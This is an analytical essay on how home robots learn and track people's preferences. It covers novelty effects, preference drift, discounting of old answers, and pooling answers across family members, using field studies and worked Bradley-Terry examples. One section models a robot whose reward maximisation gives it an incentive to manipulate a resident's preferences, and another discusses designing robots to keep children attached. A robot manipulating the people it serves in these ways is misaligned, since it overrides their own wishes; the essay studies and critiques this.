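The wider evidence is just as mixed. Karaosmanoglu and colleagues describe a loss of interest, but seven of the studies they reviewed reported benefits of longer use, such as confidence, comfort and emotional attachment. Complaints about a lack of novelty came from studies of three months or less, while the benefits appeared in both shorter and longer studies. The reviewers conclude that nobody yet knows when novelty wears off, so a designer who discards the first two weeks or two months of data can only guess whether that is the right cutoff.

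### Is novelty just noise?

Researchers have often treated novelty as a nuisance to remove, for example by letting people spend a little time with a robot before collecting data. In *Novelty Knows No Boundaries*, Smedegaard (2022) argues that this view is based on a misunderstanding of what people are doing when they meet a social robot.

In this argument, something is new to a person, in the sense that affects their behaviour, when it disrupts their usual way of making sense of a situation and they have to work out another. Social robots are unusually disruptive because they seem to have properties of both living and non-living things, categories people normally treat as exclusive. People respond by trying out interpretations, sometimes several at once. Some of the resulting attitudes may last and others will disappear, and researchers can't tell in advance which. If they discard data from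 the early period, they lose the chance to see how lasting attitudes form.

Smedegaard adds that early experiences can influence later ones. People tend to justify choices they have already made. A study that steers people into treating a robot a certain way may therefore also change how they think about it.

The Swiss households give this argument some support. Some seemed to decide for or against the Roomba right after first trying it, while others took two months or longer. Among those who decided quickly, the first reaction was a fairly good indication of the outcome.

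The argument is weaker for a vacuum cleaner than for a talking companion. Although one Swiss participant named her Roomba Elvis, only the children and one older woman treated it as a social being. But most people expected it to clean better and faster than their ordinary vacuum cleaner, passing over each spot only once, and they had to learn that a Roomba works differently and does best when left alone. Several households weren't willing to make the effort.

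Some early behaviour reflects curiosity rather than preferences. On the first day, people let the moving Roomba bump into their feet and picked it up to see what would happen. A few put it on a table to find out whether it would drive off the edge. Software that follows Jeon and colleagues in treating a person's actions as choices that reveal a reward could misinterpret being picked up as a sign that the robot was cleaning in the wrong place. Rearranged furniture is also ambiguous, since people may move a chair either to help the robot or to see how it responds.

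"Noise" has a narrower meaning in reward learning than in Smedegaard's argument. In the Bradley-Terry model, it means random errors, which tend to average out over many answers. Novelty pushes many early answers in the same direction, so its effect does not average out. Smedegaard is right to call an early answer a real response, since it may accurately reflect what the person wants that day, but it can still be a poor guide to what they will want in six months.

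### Pooling early and late answers

Suppose a robot can greet someone at breakfast with a joke or a plain "good morning". During the first weeks it asks 40 times which they prefer, and they pick the joke 32 times. Some months later it asks ten more times, and they pick the joke three times. The table gives the reward differences between the two greetings under the Bradley-Terry model.

| Answers used | Playful greeting chosen | Share | Reward difference |
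|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 32 of 40 | 80% | ln(32/8) = +1.39 |
| Late | 3 of 10 | 30% | ln(3/7) = −0.85 |
| All | 35 of 50 | 70% | ln(35/15) = +0.85 |

A positive number means the playful greeting has the higher reward. Pooling all 50 answers gives +0.85, but the late answers alone give −0.85. A robot that uses the pooled figure will keep telling jokes to someone who now turns them down seven times out of ten.

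The pooled estimate also looks more reliable because it uses more data. Its 95% confidence interval for the share of playful choices runs from about 56% to 81%. The interval for the ten late answers runs from about 11% to 60%, so those answers alone are compatible with a mild liking for jokes. The change is much harder to explain by chance. If the 35 playful choices were scattered at random among the 50 answers, three or fewer would land in the last ten only about once in 220 tries.

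Asking more questions at the start would make the estimate worse. With 400 early answers and the same 80% share, the pooled difference would be +1.31, even further from the late estimate. Later answers also correct the error slowly. If the person keeps choosing the playful greeting 30% of the time, the pooled difference falls to zero only after 60 late answers. At one question a day, the robot would keep making unwanted jokes for two months.

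The designer could give old answers less weight. In this example, the robot switches to the plain greeting if each early answer counts for less than a sixth of a late one. But someone has to choose how quickly answers lose weight, and the home studies give no single figure for this. If the ten late answers came from a week when the person was ill, a robot that discounts old answers too quickly would let those ten outweigh 40 good ones.

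Neither estimate accounts for the possibility that the person still likes playful greetings but is tired of hearing the same joke. Misty's compliments became tiresome in this way, and one of the Japanese women gave up her robot because its conversation was repetitive. In that case, the reward would depend on how often the person has heard a greeting, and a robot can't represent that unless the count is one of its features. Karaosmanoglu and colleagues found four studies in which unexpected behaviour helped keep people interested, although three stressed that a robot has to balance randomness with predictability.

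The robot could try a joke the person hasn't heard before. If they still prefer the plain greeting, they may no longer want jokes at all, which would be a lasting change in preference. If they pick the joke, the result is harder to interpret, because they may be picking it partly for its novelty. The robot would have to tell the new joke for a few weeks and then ask again.

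## Do people's preferences change while they live with a robot?

The most direct evidence comes from *Preferences, Patterns, and Wishes for Agents in the Home* (Ostrowski, Singh and colleagues, 2018), an MIT card-sorting study of 69 people aged 5 to 98. Participants lived for a month with either Jibo, a small social robot, or an Amazon Echo Dot, a smart speaker. At the beginning and end, they sorted cards to show what they would want a future device to do. The cards covered reminders, information, suggestions, things the device might share with them, other people trying to reach them, and other people sharing things with them. Only 34 completed both sessions and the month at home.

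Before the month, older adults were the keenest on a device that shared things with them or let other people reach them, followed by children and then younger adults. Afterwards the three generations had similar preferences, and all had become more comfortable with both ideas. People still disagreed about suggestions. At the start, every generation had objected to suggestions that intruded on their autonomy, such as taking a nap or eating something.

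Participants also recorded how they used the devices, and their use still differed by generation. Children and older adults mostly used the social features and entertainment, while younger adults mostly used practical functions. Software that learned only from use would not have detected that the generations' stated preferences had converged.

The study was a short workshop paper with no statistical tests and no comparison group, so it can show that people's answers changed but not that living with the devices changed them. If the first results cover everyone and the second only those who finished, some of the convergence may be due to dropouts. Some could also be due to chance, because 34 people in three generations is about 11 per group, and a small group that gives unusual answers once will tend to give more ordinary ones the next time. A group that sorted the cards twice, a month apart,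 without a device at home would have shown how much convergence to expect anyway. Novelty could also have affected the second set of answers, since people gave them after only a month.

### Changes over months and years

De Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk (2018), in *A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology*, followed people for longer. They interviewed 21 people who had Karotz, a rabbit-shaped robot 30 centimetres high that read out news, weather forecasts and reminders. They divided the process of accepting a robot into six phases: people form expectations, encounter the robot, decide to adopt it, adapt it to their needs, integrate it into their routines and finally identify with it as a personal object. They timed an interview for the expected start of each phase, and coded 1,663 experiences from what people said. The table shows four kinds of experience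 as a percentage of all those coded in each round of interviews.

| Phase and time | People interviewed | Exploring | Personalising | Growing familiar | Routines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation, 2 weeks before | 21 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Encounter, first day | 21 | 13% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Adoption, 2 weeks | 18 | 21% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| Adaptation, 1 month | 17 | 15% | 11% | 13% | 2% |
| Integration, 2 months | 13 | 7% | 11% | 21% | 10% |
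| Identification, 6 months | 7 | 1% | 8% | 22% | 9% |

After two months, participants said the novelty had gone completely, but they were still changing the robot's settings and adding applications. De Graaf and colleagues conclude that losing the sense of novelty and forming habits are separate processes. So even if a robot waits for early enthusiasm to fade before learning people's preferences, those preferences may not have settled.

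The order of the phases is less well supported. The interviewers adapted some questions to the phase they expected participants to be in, which probably made participants more likely to talk about experiences that matched that phase. The researchers also found that participants had not fully reached the last phase after six months, and they warn against tying the phases to fixed dates.

The interviews contain one apparent change in preferences. On the first day, most participants valued practical functions such as reminders and the weather forecast. At six months, only seven participants remained, and most of them said they valued the robot's sociability more than its usefulness. The difference may reflect who dropped out. Comparing the seven people's later answers with their first-day answers would show whether any of them had changed their mind.

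In *Fluidity in the Phased Framework of Technology Acceptance*, Baggett, Simecek and colleagues (2025) applied the same phases to four older adults who each had a telepresence robot, a video-call screen on wheels, for seven months. The participants moved back and forth between phases or experienced several at once. One participant, Sasha, had expected to be wary of the robot. By the end she had named it Bob, and she was sad when a researcher took it apart to remove it. Her signs of identification were most frequent in the third month, but her signs of integration, which comes earlier in the framework, peaked in the sixth.

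Some of this movement may come from the coding method. The researchers used eight codes for identification, including any mention of a benefit or a drawback, and between one and four for most other phases. People could therefore show signs of identification on the day they first saw the robot. Still, the differences between the four histories are a good reason not to assume that everyone's preferences settle after the same number of weeks.

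*The robot that stayed* (Zhao and McEwen, 2025) is the longest follow-up of a household robot's users. The researchers returned to families in the Toronto area who had bought Luka, a robot that reads picture books aloud. The children were three to six years old in the original 2021 study and seven to ten at the follow-up. Eighteen of the 19 families the researchers reached still had the robot. The families estimated that they used it much less after the first year and only occasionally by the third and fourth.

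Luka started as a tutor, but over time it became a friend, a keepsake or a tool. Ten families still used it occasionally for stories or entertainment, and some parents programmed it to give greetings or reminders. Emma, a girl in the study, said, "I'm the teacher now and Luka is my student sometimes." In another family, a nine-year-old boy cried when the battery ran out because he thought they had killed the robot. Twelve families described an emotional bond with it, and 11 stressed its value as a reminder of the child's early years.

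Many of these families would have objected if someone had taken their robot away, even though a usage log would have shown that they hardly used it. The reward for using a robot can fall while the reward for keeping it stays high, and a log only provides evidence about the reward for using it. The evidence about the families' earlier feelings is weaker, because it relies on what they remembered four years later. The account also includes the one family that gave its robot away among those that displayed it, with a name plaque the child had made, but leaves unclear whether the plaque came first.

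Preferences can also change from one day to the next. In *Factors that Affect Personalization of Robots for Older Adults*, Stegner, Senft and Mutlu (2024) reflected on two field studies in a care facility, including one in which residents designed tasks for a mobile robot with an arm, such as delivering mail or a cup of water, and then tried them out in realistic conditions. Their preferences changed as they gained experience with the robot, but also with their mood and condition on the day. One resident's dexterity and mobility depended heavily on whether they had recently taken their medication. Another sometimes could not hear the robot speak because they were not wearing a hearing aid or its batteries had run out. Visitors could also change how a resident wanted the robot to behave.

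A care facility has staff, rules and shared spaces that most homes lack, so these observations may not show how often such changes happen in homes. But hearing aid batteries run out in homes too, and a robot that treated a request to speak up as a permanent preference would be too loud the next day, when the hearing aid was working again.

Experience also affects people differently. In the museum study of blind people with a guide robot, Hata and colleagues found that some participants became more confident over three weeks, while others stayed the same or became less confident in the last week. *Understanding changes and stability*, a study of older people's use of technology at home, found periods of change and periods of stability. Changed needs, other people's influence and competing ways to do the same thing could all disrupt use, but some people kept their habits through disruption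 better than others.

### Five explanations for a changed answer

Residents of the care facility chose, among other things, how the robot should enter their room. Suppose a resident says in January that it should knock and wait for an answer, but in April says it should knock and come straight in. The change has at least five possible explanations, and each would mean treating the January answer differently.

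| Explanation | What happened | Evidence for it | What to do with the January answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference drift | She has come to care less about privacy | The change lasts although the robot and her circumstances are the same, and she knew both options well in January | Replace it |
| Discovery | She had never tried waiting, and found calling out every time tiresome | Her answer changes soon after she tries the options, then settles | Give it little weight |
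| New context | Her hearing has worsened, so she misses the knock | Her old answer returns when she gets a better hearing aid | Keep it for days when she can hear |
| Change in the robot | An update stopped it bumping into her furniture, so she no longer supervises it | Her answer changes after the update, and she still prefers waiting if it behaves as before | Keep it for the old behaviour |
| Noise | She hardly minds either way | Her answers also vary when the robot repeats the question within a day or two | Combine it with the April answer |

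The robot's software needs more than the two answers to choose between these explanations. It needs at least the date of each answer, the software version the robot was running, and some description of the circumstances, such as who was present. It also helps to know whether the person had tried both options.

Noise is the easiest to measure, because the robot can repeat some questions before anything has had time to change. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who picks an option 80% of the time will answer the same question differently on two occasions with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, even if their preferences are stable. If their preferences had changed so that they now picked that option only 30% of the time, an old and a new answer would differ with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%.

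Even a difference this large takes many questions to detect. If 20 questions were repeated within a day or two and another 20 after three months, the gap between 32% and 62% would be only about twice its standard error. A household might reasonably refuse to answer that many questions about how a robot comes through a door.

A company can study the effects of changes in the robot more easily than a single household can. It could send an update to half of its customers first and ask both halves the same questions. If only the updated half changes its answers, the update is the likely cause. The effects of context take time to test, because the robot has to wait for the old circumstances to return. If a robot learns in July that the family wants dinner cleared away late, it may not find out until September whether the family's preference has changed or only differs in summer.

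A robot cannot always recognize a temporary change in preference when it happens. *AdaHome* (2026) tested a smart-home assistant on artificial sequences of requests, including the pattern A, A, B, A, where the user departs from a preference once and then returns to it. After the third request, the assistant cannot know whether B is a one-off or the start of a new habit, and only the fourth request provides evidence. In the same tests, a comparison system that retrieved stored preferences was 52.5% accurate even when the user's preferences stayed the same. Someone who judged only by how often the user had to correct the system could mistake that kind of memory failure for a change in preferences.

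Drift and discovery are the hardest to separate. The distinction assumes that the resident already had a preference in January and was mistaken about it. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) draw on decades of psychology and economics to argue that people often construct a preference while choosing. If so, the resident may not yet have had a preference in January for the answer to be right or wrong about.

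The distinction between discovery and drift is still useful in practice. Discovery should slow once the person has tried the available options, so a robot can gradually ask less, but drift can continue for years. A five-year-old who loves having Luka read picture books aloud, for example, will usually want something else at nine. Children without a robot outgrow picture books too, so drift does not imply that the robot caused it.

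### Discounting old answers

A simple way for a robot to track changing preferences is to multiply the weight of every old answer by a factor g, between 0 and 1, each time a new answer arrives. The latest answer has weight 1, the one before it has weight g, the one before that g², and so on. The robot estimates how often the person prefers option A by dividing the total weight of the answers for A by the total weight of all answers. When g is 1, every answer counts equally, however old it is.

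After a long series of answers, the average age of the evidence is g / (1 − g) answers. The estimate is about as precise as one from (1 + g) / (1 − g) equally weighted answers. With g = 0.9, the second formula gives 1.9 / 0.1, or 19 answers, so the standard error near a share of 50% is 0.5 / √19, or about 11 percentage points. The table compares this with a slower rate of forgetting.

| | g = 0.9 | g = 0.98 |
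|---|---|---|
| Average age of the evidence | 9 answers | 49 answers |
| Equivalent number of equal answers | 19 | 99 |
| Standard error near 50% | 11 points | 5 points |
| New answers needed to detect a reversal from 80% to 30%, on average | 9 | 46 |
| Chance of favouring the wrong option when the true share is 60% | about 19% | about 2% |

The last two rows show the trade-off. At one question a day, the faster learner would take about nine days to stop telling jokes at breakfast to someone who has gone off them, and the slower one would take about six and a half weeks. But if a person has a mild, steady preference for jokes, the faster learner would wrongly favour the plain greeting about a fifth of the time, and the robot would seem to them to keep changing its behaviour for no reason.

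If the robot discounts evidence by the number of answers, the age of that evidence depends on how often it asks questions. With g = 0.9, the average evidence is nine days old if the robot asks one question a day, and nine weeks old if it asks one a week. A designer who wants the robot to forget at a steady pace over the year has to discount by time instead.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, developed a method of this kind for training language models. It uses a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which rewards can change over time, and gives comparisons exponentially less weight as they age. In their tests, the method clearly beat methods that don't account for drift, and did about as well as the standard method when there was no drift.

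Those tests used simulated changes. For example, one automatic judge labeled the older comparisons and another labeled the newer ones, with a sudden or gradual switch between them. This is a fair test of whether the method can follow a known change. But the datasets were far larger than one household could provide, and the simulated changes were all of the kind that discounting handles well.

At home, discounting treats all five explanations as if they were drift. This works reasonably well for discovery, since old answers based on inexperience deserve less weight, but badly for context. With g = 0.9, an answer counts for only 4% of its original weight after 30 more questions. If a family prefers the robot to stay in its dock when the grandchildren visit, the robot could forget this between school holidays and have to ask again every time. For noise, discounting discards evidence that could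 have made the robot's estimate more precise.

### Can a robot change what people want?

Discounting also assumes that preferences change independently of the robot, though a robot that lives with someone for years may influence what they want. Carroll and colleagues created a mathematical model of this problem called the dynamic-reward Markov decision process.

An ordinary Markov decision process describes a system that acts repeatedly. It consists of the situations the system could be in, the actions available, the probability that each action leads to each new situation, and one reward function. The system looks for the way of acting with the highest expected total reward. The dynamic version adds the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how they judge the system's actions, such as their beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and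 the system's actions can change the person's cognitive state.

Someone then has to decide which reward function should count. Two of the options are:

- **Real-time reward:** the person's reward function on each day judges what happens on that day.
- **Initial reward:** the person's reward function on the first day judges every day.

Suppose that each evening a companion robot can either start a conversation or stay quiet. A quiet evening is worth 0 to the resident. At first the resident dislikes being talked to, so a conversation is worth −1. One conversation changes their mind, and conversations on the following evenings are worth +1 until a quiet evening returns them to their original preference.

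If the robot maximises the real-time reward over two evenings, talking on both gives −1 + 1 = 0, the same as staying quiet. Talking every evening gives +1 over three evenings and +28 over 30. A robot that plans for three or more evenings will therefore start talking to someone who has asked it not to. It will do this even if nobody programmed it to manipulate people, because changing the resident's mind is one way to get a higher total.

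The example has the same structure as one from Carroll and colleagues, in which a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Most people would object to that outcome, but they may feel differently about a lonely resident who comes to enjoy an evening conversation. The numbers are identical in both examples, so the mathematics cannot show which kind of influence is acceptable.

Using the initial reward would keep the robot quiet in this case. It also resembles the common practice of learning a reward function once and then optimising it for a long time. But it can lock people into whatever they wanted at the start. If the robot learned its reward function while the resident enjoyed the conversations, it would keep starting them after the resident had grown tired, and would try to make the resident enjoy them again. Retraining it occasionally might not help, because by then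 the robot may have persuaded the resident to give the same answers again.

Planning over a shorter period removes some of these incentives. A robot that considers only tonight has no reason to accept a −1 for the sake of later evenings. But short-term planning can encourage other kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts people immediately but makes them trust later recommendations less. A household robot could similarly announce that it has important news whenever someone walks past.

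The most cautious proposal in the paper allows the robot to influence someone only if the result scores at least as high as the robot doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. In the conversation example, the resident's original reward function gives 30 evenings of talking a total of −30, so the robot would have to stay quiet forever. That protects the resident from unwanted influence but also prevents them from finding out that they like the conversations.

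The model does not show how serious this problem is for the robots in people's homes. It assumes that the designer already knows every reward function a person could have and how the robot's actions change which one they have. Its examples are deliberately simple, and Carroll and colleagues leave tests with real human data to future work. A robot that learns a few weights and uses them to plan one coffee delivery also has little incentive to change its owner's preferences. The incentive should be stronger for a companion robot whose software learns over months to maximise how often people use it.

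The home studies lack the comparison needed to measure a robot's influence on people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues define influence as any difference from how a person's reward function would have changed if the system had taken no action. The closest practical equivalent to that no-action case is a group of similar households without an active robot. Without such a group, the MIT researchers could not tell whether the devices had made people more comfortable with being reached through them, or whether sorting the cards a second time would have had the same effect.

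Designers can also influence people deliberately. Zhao and McEwen found that families who felt Luka needed their care were very likely to keep it. They suggest that as a child grows up and no longer needs the robot's lessons, it could keep the child engaged by expressing more needs, such as asking to be charged. They acknowledge that strong attachment can cause distress when a robot breaks or goes away, and recommend planning for its retirement. But a robot that followed this suggestion would be designed to make the child want to keep using it. If it also counted each charge as evidence of what the child wanted, it would be measuring the effect of its own requests.

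### Replies to the problem of influence

Son and colleagues compare their discounting method with two of the objectives in the earlier paper. Their method favours what people want at the end of data collection, and later users interact with a model based on past preferences. That is a clear choice about whose judgement counts, but it does not address the possibility that the system itself changed the preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that personalisation does not solve the problem either, because a system that targets someone's current preferences still fails to account for later changes in the person or in society.

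Kanwal and Tran go further and argue that designers should deliberately control how a robot influences people's values. They want those values to develop coherently, without manipulation and from accurate information, in ways that people endorse on reflection. They also divide preferences into layers, from immediate wants, through practical goals and a person's sense of identity, to lasting values. A resident might enjoy having a robot fetch everything but also want to stay active enough to live independently. A robot that learned only from evening requests for tea could satisfy the wish to have things fetched at the expense of the wish to stay active.

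This approach handles the conversation example better than a rule that forbids all influence, since the robot could openly offer a few conversations and let the resident decide whether to continue. But reflection does not always settle the question, because Bob might sincerely endorse the conspiracy theories after adopting them, and the designer would still have to decide whether his endorsement counts. The requirement for accurate information probably rules out Bob's case, but it helps less with a child who has become attached to a reading robot and knows it is a machine.

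Asking about preferences can change them too. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people valued an option more after choosing it, especially when their original preference was weak or uncertain. A new owner probably has many weak preferences about robots. If the robot asks dozens of questions in the first week, answering them may partly create the preferences it then tries to satisfy. A company could test this by randomly giving some households many early questions and others a few, then asking both groups the same questions six months later.

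## Whose preferences should the robot learn when a household disagrees?

A household's answers can also conflict because different people gave them. If a robot hears "remind us at eight" on Monday and "nine is better" on Tuesday, one person may have changed their mind, or a parent may have answered on Monday and a child on Tuesday.

### A reminder robot in eight family homes

In *Designing Robots for Families*, Xu, Michaelis and colleagues (2026) tested a robot that had to deal with several people at once. They visited ten families with at least one child aged 7 to 14 and asked each family to choose about five routines a robot could support, such as bedtime or screen-time limits. Eight families then had the robot at home for about four days. The robot, a Temi, is a screen on wheels that can drive itself around one floor. It took photographs at places the family had agreed on, and AI models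 checked the photographs for signs that a reminder was due.

Temi gave 77 reminders, from two in one home to 25 in another. The camera triggered 49 of them, and family members got the other 28 by checking the screen. Technical problems kept the robot on its charging dock throughout one deployment, and four other families lost time when it failed to dock and its battery ran out.

People in seven of the eight families appreciated that parents could hand over the nagging to the robot, and five families felt that the children took reminders better from the robot than from a parent. But the robot couldn't make anyone obey. When it told one boy to go to bed, he answered "shut up, robot". Another boy, who had usually used his iPad in the living room, spent most of his screen time upstairs, possibly to avoid the robot. A third said its reminders didn't motivate him much because it couldn't punish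 him, unless it told his parents.

Parents and children disagreed only partly about whether they wanted the reminders. The son in the family where the robot was told to shut up also said that some reminders had helped him, including ones he would never have looked up on the screen. A robot that learned only from his reaction at bedtime would have missed this.

The routines on offer reflected parents' priorities, though. Xu and colleagues gave families 20 to choose from, all taken from a list of routines parents thought a robot could help with, and 16 of them centred on children. Seven of the ten families chose time limits on children's fun activities, more than chose any other routine. The children took part in the design sessions, but a robot that went on to learn from these families would have started with what the parents wanted.

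Timing also caused problems. Families wanted the robot to give each reminder within a short period, because a reminder at the wrong moment is irrelevant, but a shorter period makes the robot more likely to fail to give the reminder in time. Some also wanted to limit how often it repeated itself. The robot still reminded one boy about screen time while he was reading a book with a friend. For several nights, another family ate dinner on the patio, where the robot could hardly remind them to put their phones away.

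In one home, the robot mistook a daughter for her mother and gave her a reminder meant for the mother. The families mostly laughed about such mistakes. But a robot that was learning from reactions could have recorded the daughter's response as her mother's preference.

The robot also became involved in arguments. One mother was trying to get her son to help with dinner when Temi came over with a reminder. She asked it, half joking, whether it had anything to say about family cooperation, and it gave a short speech in favour. She appreciated the support, but to her son, the supposedly neutral robot had taken his mother's side. Xu and colleagues suggest that involving parents could make reminders more effective, but warn that this could change the roles of parent and robot and raise questions about what family members may learn about each other.

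Four days is too short to show whether the children would have kept listening, as several families pointed out. The researchers also acknowledge that their account underrepresents the children's views. They interviewed parents and children together, so a child who disliked the robot may have been reluctant to say so in front of a parent who loved it.

### Main users and everyone else

Adults can disagree about a robot too, partly because they use it differently. In the Swiss Roomba study, Fink and colleagues found that women made 67% of the recorded uses and men made 23%. On average, women rated the robot's usefulness at 4.4 out of 7 and men rated it at 5.2. The women, as the main users, judged how well it vacuumed, while the men were more inclined to judge whether a robot that helps with cleaning is useful to have.

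The difference was not statistically significant, but family members rated the robot together, which could have led them to hide some disagreement. The effect of being a woman also can't be separated from the effect of being the main user. Being the main user is at least a plausible explanation. One mother said that "since my husband never vacuums it's only me using it", so he had little opportunity to notice the crumbs the robot left behind.

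A robot that learned from its usage log would have given the women's behaviour almost three times as much weight as the men's. That seems reasonable for deciding how thoroughly to clean, but less so for deciding when to make noise, because people who never press the button hear it too. Fink and colleagues also observed that people who lived alone found it easier to rearrange their homes for the robot. In shared homes, even moving a troublesome carpet could require everyone's agreement.

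Researchers often overlook the rest of the household. In *Toward Family-Robot Interactions*, Cagiltay and Mutlu (2024) screened 198 papers on social robots for children and found that relatives mostly gave consent or watched, and rarely took an active part. Most were parents, especially mothers; siblings and grandparents were underrepresented. But relatives can affect use without touching the robot. In *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities*, Xu, Kirkorian and colleagues (2026) placed a robot with ten families for a week and found that use depended partly on how the parents guided the activities. A log of a child's sessions therefore partly reflects what the parent did.

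### Older people, relatives and carers

Relatives often set up the technology in older people's homes and fix it when it fails, according to the review *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026). The person who chooses the settings may therefore live somewhere else. The review adds that clinicians may ask for detailed data while residents want strict limits on recording, and that staff may value time-saving automation while families want more human contact.

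The clearest field evidence of such conflicts comes from care homes, where relatives use telepresence robots to visit by video. *The Impact of Telepresence Robots on Family Caregivers and Residents* describes robots that relatives controlled and that residents could not use to start a call. One resident said the robot moved towards her while she was sitting and she didn't know how to use it. "I feel helpless," she said. Another pointed out that he could simply phone his family.

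Relatives in *Care partner experience with telepresence robots in long-term care during COVID-19 pandemic* liked the same arrangement because they could call without asking busy staff for help or requiring the resident to hold a device. In *Working with a robot in hospital and long-term care homes*, staff at one care home covered the robot, and relatives complained that it was covered when they called. A supervisor said that staff had since become more comfortable and stopped covering it.

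Frequent calls in a usage log would mainly be evidence of what the relatives wanted. The robot could learn more about the resident's wishes if the resident could decline calls. *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology* reports that experts on technology for older people consider a roaming video robot an extreme violation of privacy if the resident can't decline its calls.

These experiences come from a few people in care homes, partly during a pandemic that restricted visits. The evidence on carers in private homes is more about what people expect from robots than about what happened when they had one. In interviews for *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026), six carers wanted the robot to notify them directly when someone needed help. One participant hoped it could get a person with dementia back to bed without disturbing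 the carer. Another said it should know whether the person "likes being told or asked". Carers also often chose not to correct someone who was disoriented. They did this to keep the person calm, so it would be a mistake for software to treat it as neglect or as a sign that the carer hadn't noticed.

Carers can also be wrong about the person they care for. In *A Socially Assistive Robot for Stroke Patients*, relatives worried that patients would stop cooperating with an exercise robot, but the patients did not raise this concern. The researchers suggest that this worry may have been misplaced. Relatives also disagree with each other. In *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies*, one adult child compared sharing a parent's data to "being in a boarding school, all controlled", while another thought privacy was unnecessary between relatives.

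### What happens when a robot pools the answers

Suppose a parent prefers an 8 pm bedtime reminder to a 9 pm one 90% of the time, and a child prefers the 9 pm one 90% of the time. The robot asks them both but doesn't record who answered. The table shows what it would learn under the Bradley-Terry model, where a positive reward difference favours 8 pm.

| Answers used | Share for 8 pm | Reward difference |
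|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 90% | ln(0.9/0.1) = +2.20 |
| Child only | 10% | ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20 |
| Both, equally often | 50% | 0 |
| Both, parent three times as often | 70% | ln(0.7/0.3) = +0.85 |

In this family, either time the robot chooses goes against someone's wishes nine times out of ten. But with equal numbers of answers, the household looks like one person who wouldn't mind either time.

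If the parent answers three times as often, the pooled share for 8 pm is (3 × 90% + 10%) / 4, or 70%. The robot chooses the option with the higher reward, so the child gets an 8 pm reminder every night, rather than on 70% of nights. The three-to-one ratio is realistic, since it is close to the ratio of women's to men's Roomba use in the Swiss homes. The parent's opinion can count more just because the parent is nearer to the robot when it asks, without anyone in the family deciding that it should.

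More answers would make the robot more certain of the 70%, but no fairer to the child. Waiting might resolve some disagreements, since the generations in the MIT card-sorting study gave more similar answers after a month, but it probably won't resolve the one between parents and children about bedtime.

### Pooling as a vote

With three or more options, the effect of pooling is harder to see. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data, such as who is answering. They proved that when there is hidden context, standard Bradley-Terry learning ranks the options by their Borda count. In Borda voting, a candidate earns points for every rival that a voter ranks below them. Here, an option's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another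 option in the pooled answers.

The proof assumes unlimited answers, pairs of options chosen uniformly at random, and a reward function that can assign any number to each option. A household robot gets few answers, may choose its questions strategically, and often has a reward function that uses only a short list of features. The theorem therefore describes an ideal case, but it helps show what kind of decision results from pooling people's answers.

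Suppose the parent now gives 60% of the answers and ranks the times from best to worst as 8:00, 8:30, 9:00. The child gives the other 40% and ranks them 8:30, 9:00, 8:00. To keep the arithmetic simple, both always answer according to their ranking.

| Time | Against 8:00 | Against 8:30 | Against 9:00 | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 8:30 | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
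| 9:00 | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The robot would choose 8:30 because both people prefer it to 9:00, even though 8:00 beats each of the other times by 60% to 40%. Many families would consider this a sensible compromise. But if the designer removed 9:00, which is nobody's first choice, from the list, the robot would choose 8:00.

The parent could also get 8:00 by lying. If they claimed to prefer 9:00 to 8:30, the Borda counts would become 60% for 8:00, 40% for 8:30 and 50% for 9:00. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who contribute to pooled learning can have an incentive to misreport their preferences this way. A parent who knows no voting theory might still notice that the robot keeps choosing 8:30 and start complaining about 8:30 at every opportunity.

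Pooling can also ignore how strongly people feel. For example, four adults might share a flat, one of whom works nights and sleeps until the afternoon. Having the robot vacuum at noon instead of in the evening is worth +1 to each of the other three and −10 to the night worker. If everyone always chooses the time they prefer, noon wins with 75% of the answers, although its average value is (3 − 10) / 4, or −1.75. If people instead made mistakes as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the answers would partly reflect how strongly they feel, but noon would still win with about 55%.

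Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. The ranking learned from comparisons can match it, for instance when people's differences are random and distributed the same way for every option. That condition fails if a night worker objects specifically to noise during the day. However, a robot that gave strong feelings their full weight would favour whoever had, or claimed to have, the most extreme views.

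The researchers propose estimating a range of rewards for each option instead of one number. A wide range suggests that something missing from the data, possibly a second person, is affecting the answers. They tested this on comparisons of chatbot responses, where some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The responses explained 89% of the estimated variation in reward for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the researchers mixed the two. The method detected the conflict without labels showing which answers belonged to which group.

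However, it would not help with a simple choice between 8 pm and 9 pm. If the pooled answers split evenly, the two times have the same average reward, but the ranges around that average could be narrow or wide. To tell which, the robot would need to compare the times with other options or find out who was answering.

### A separate model for each person

If the robot knows who is answering, it can learn a reward function for each person. In the bedtime example this takes few questions. After ten answers each, the parent might have chosen 8 pm nine times and the child once. If they had the same preferences, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 900 tries.

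Separate models work best for behaviour that affects one person at a time, such as how loudly the robot speaks to someone or how close it comes. They also protect a quiet member of the household from being outvoted by someone who answers more often.

But the robot has to recognise people reliably, and Temi confused a mother with her daughter. Each model also has less data to learn from. Kim and colleagues tested individual models in a simulation with 30 scripted users, who each labelled 50 or 100 short clips of a moving robot as good or bad. They attribute the individual models' poorer results to unstable learning caused by too few labels per person.

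Separate models also can't settle a shared decision. The robot would learn a reward difference of +2.20 for the parent and −2.20 for the child, but it would still have to choose a time. It could alternate, giving each person their preferred time every other night. A single reward for each time of day can't express alternation, because the choice also depends on whose turn it was yesterday.

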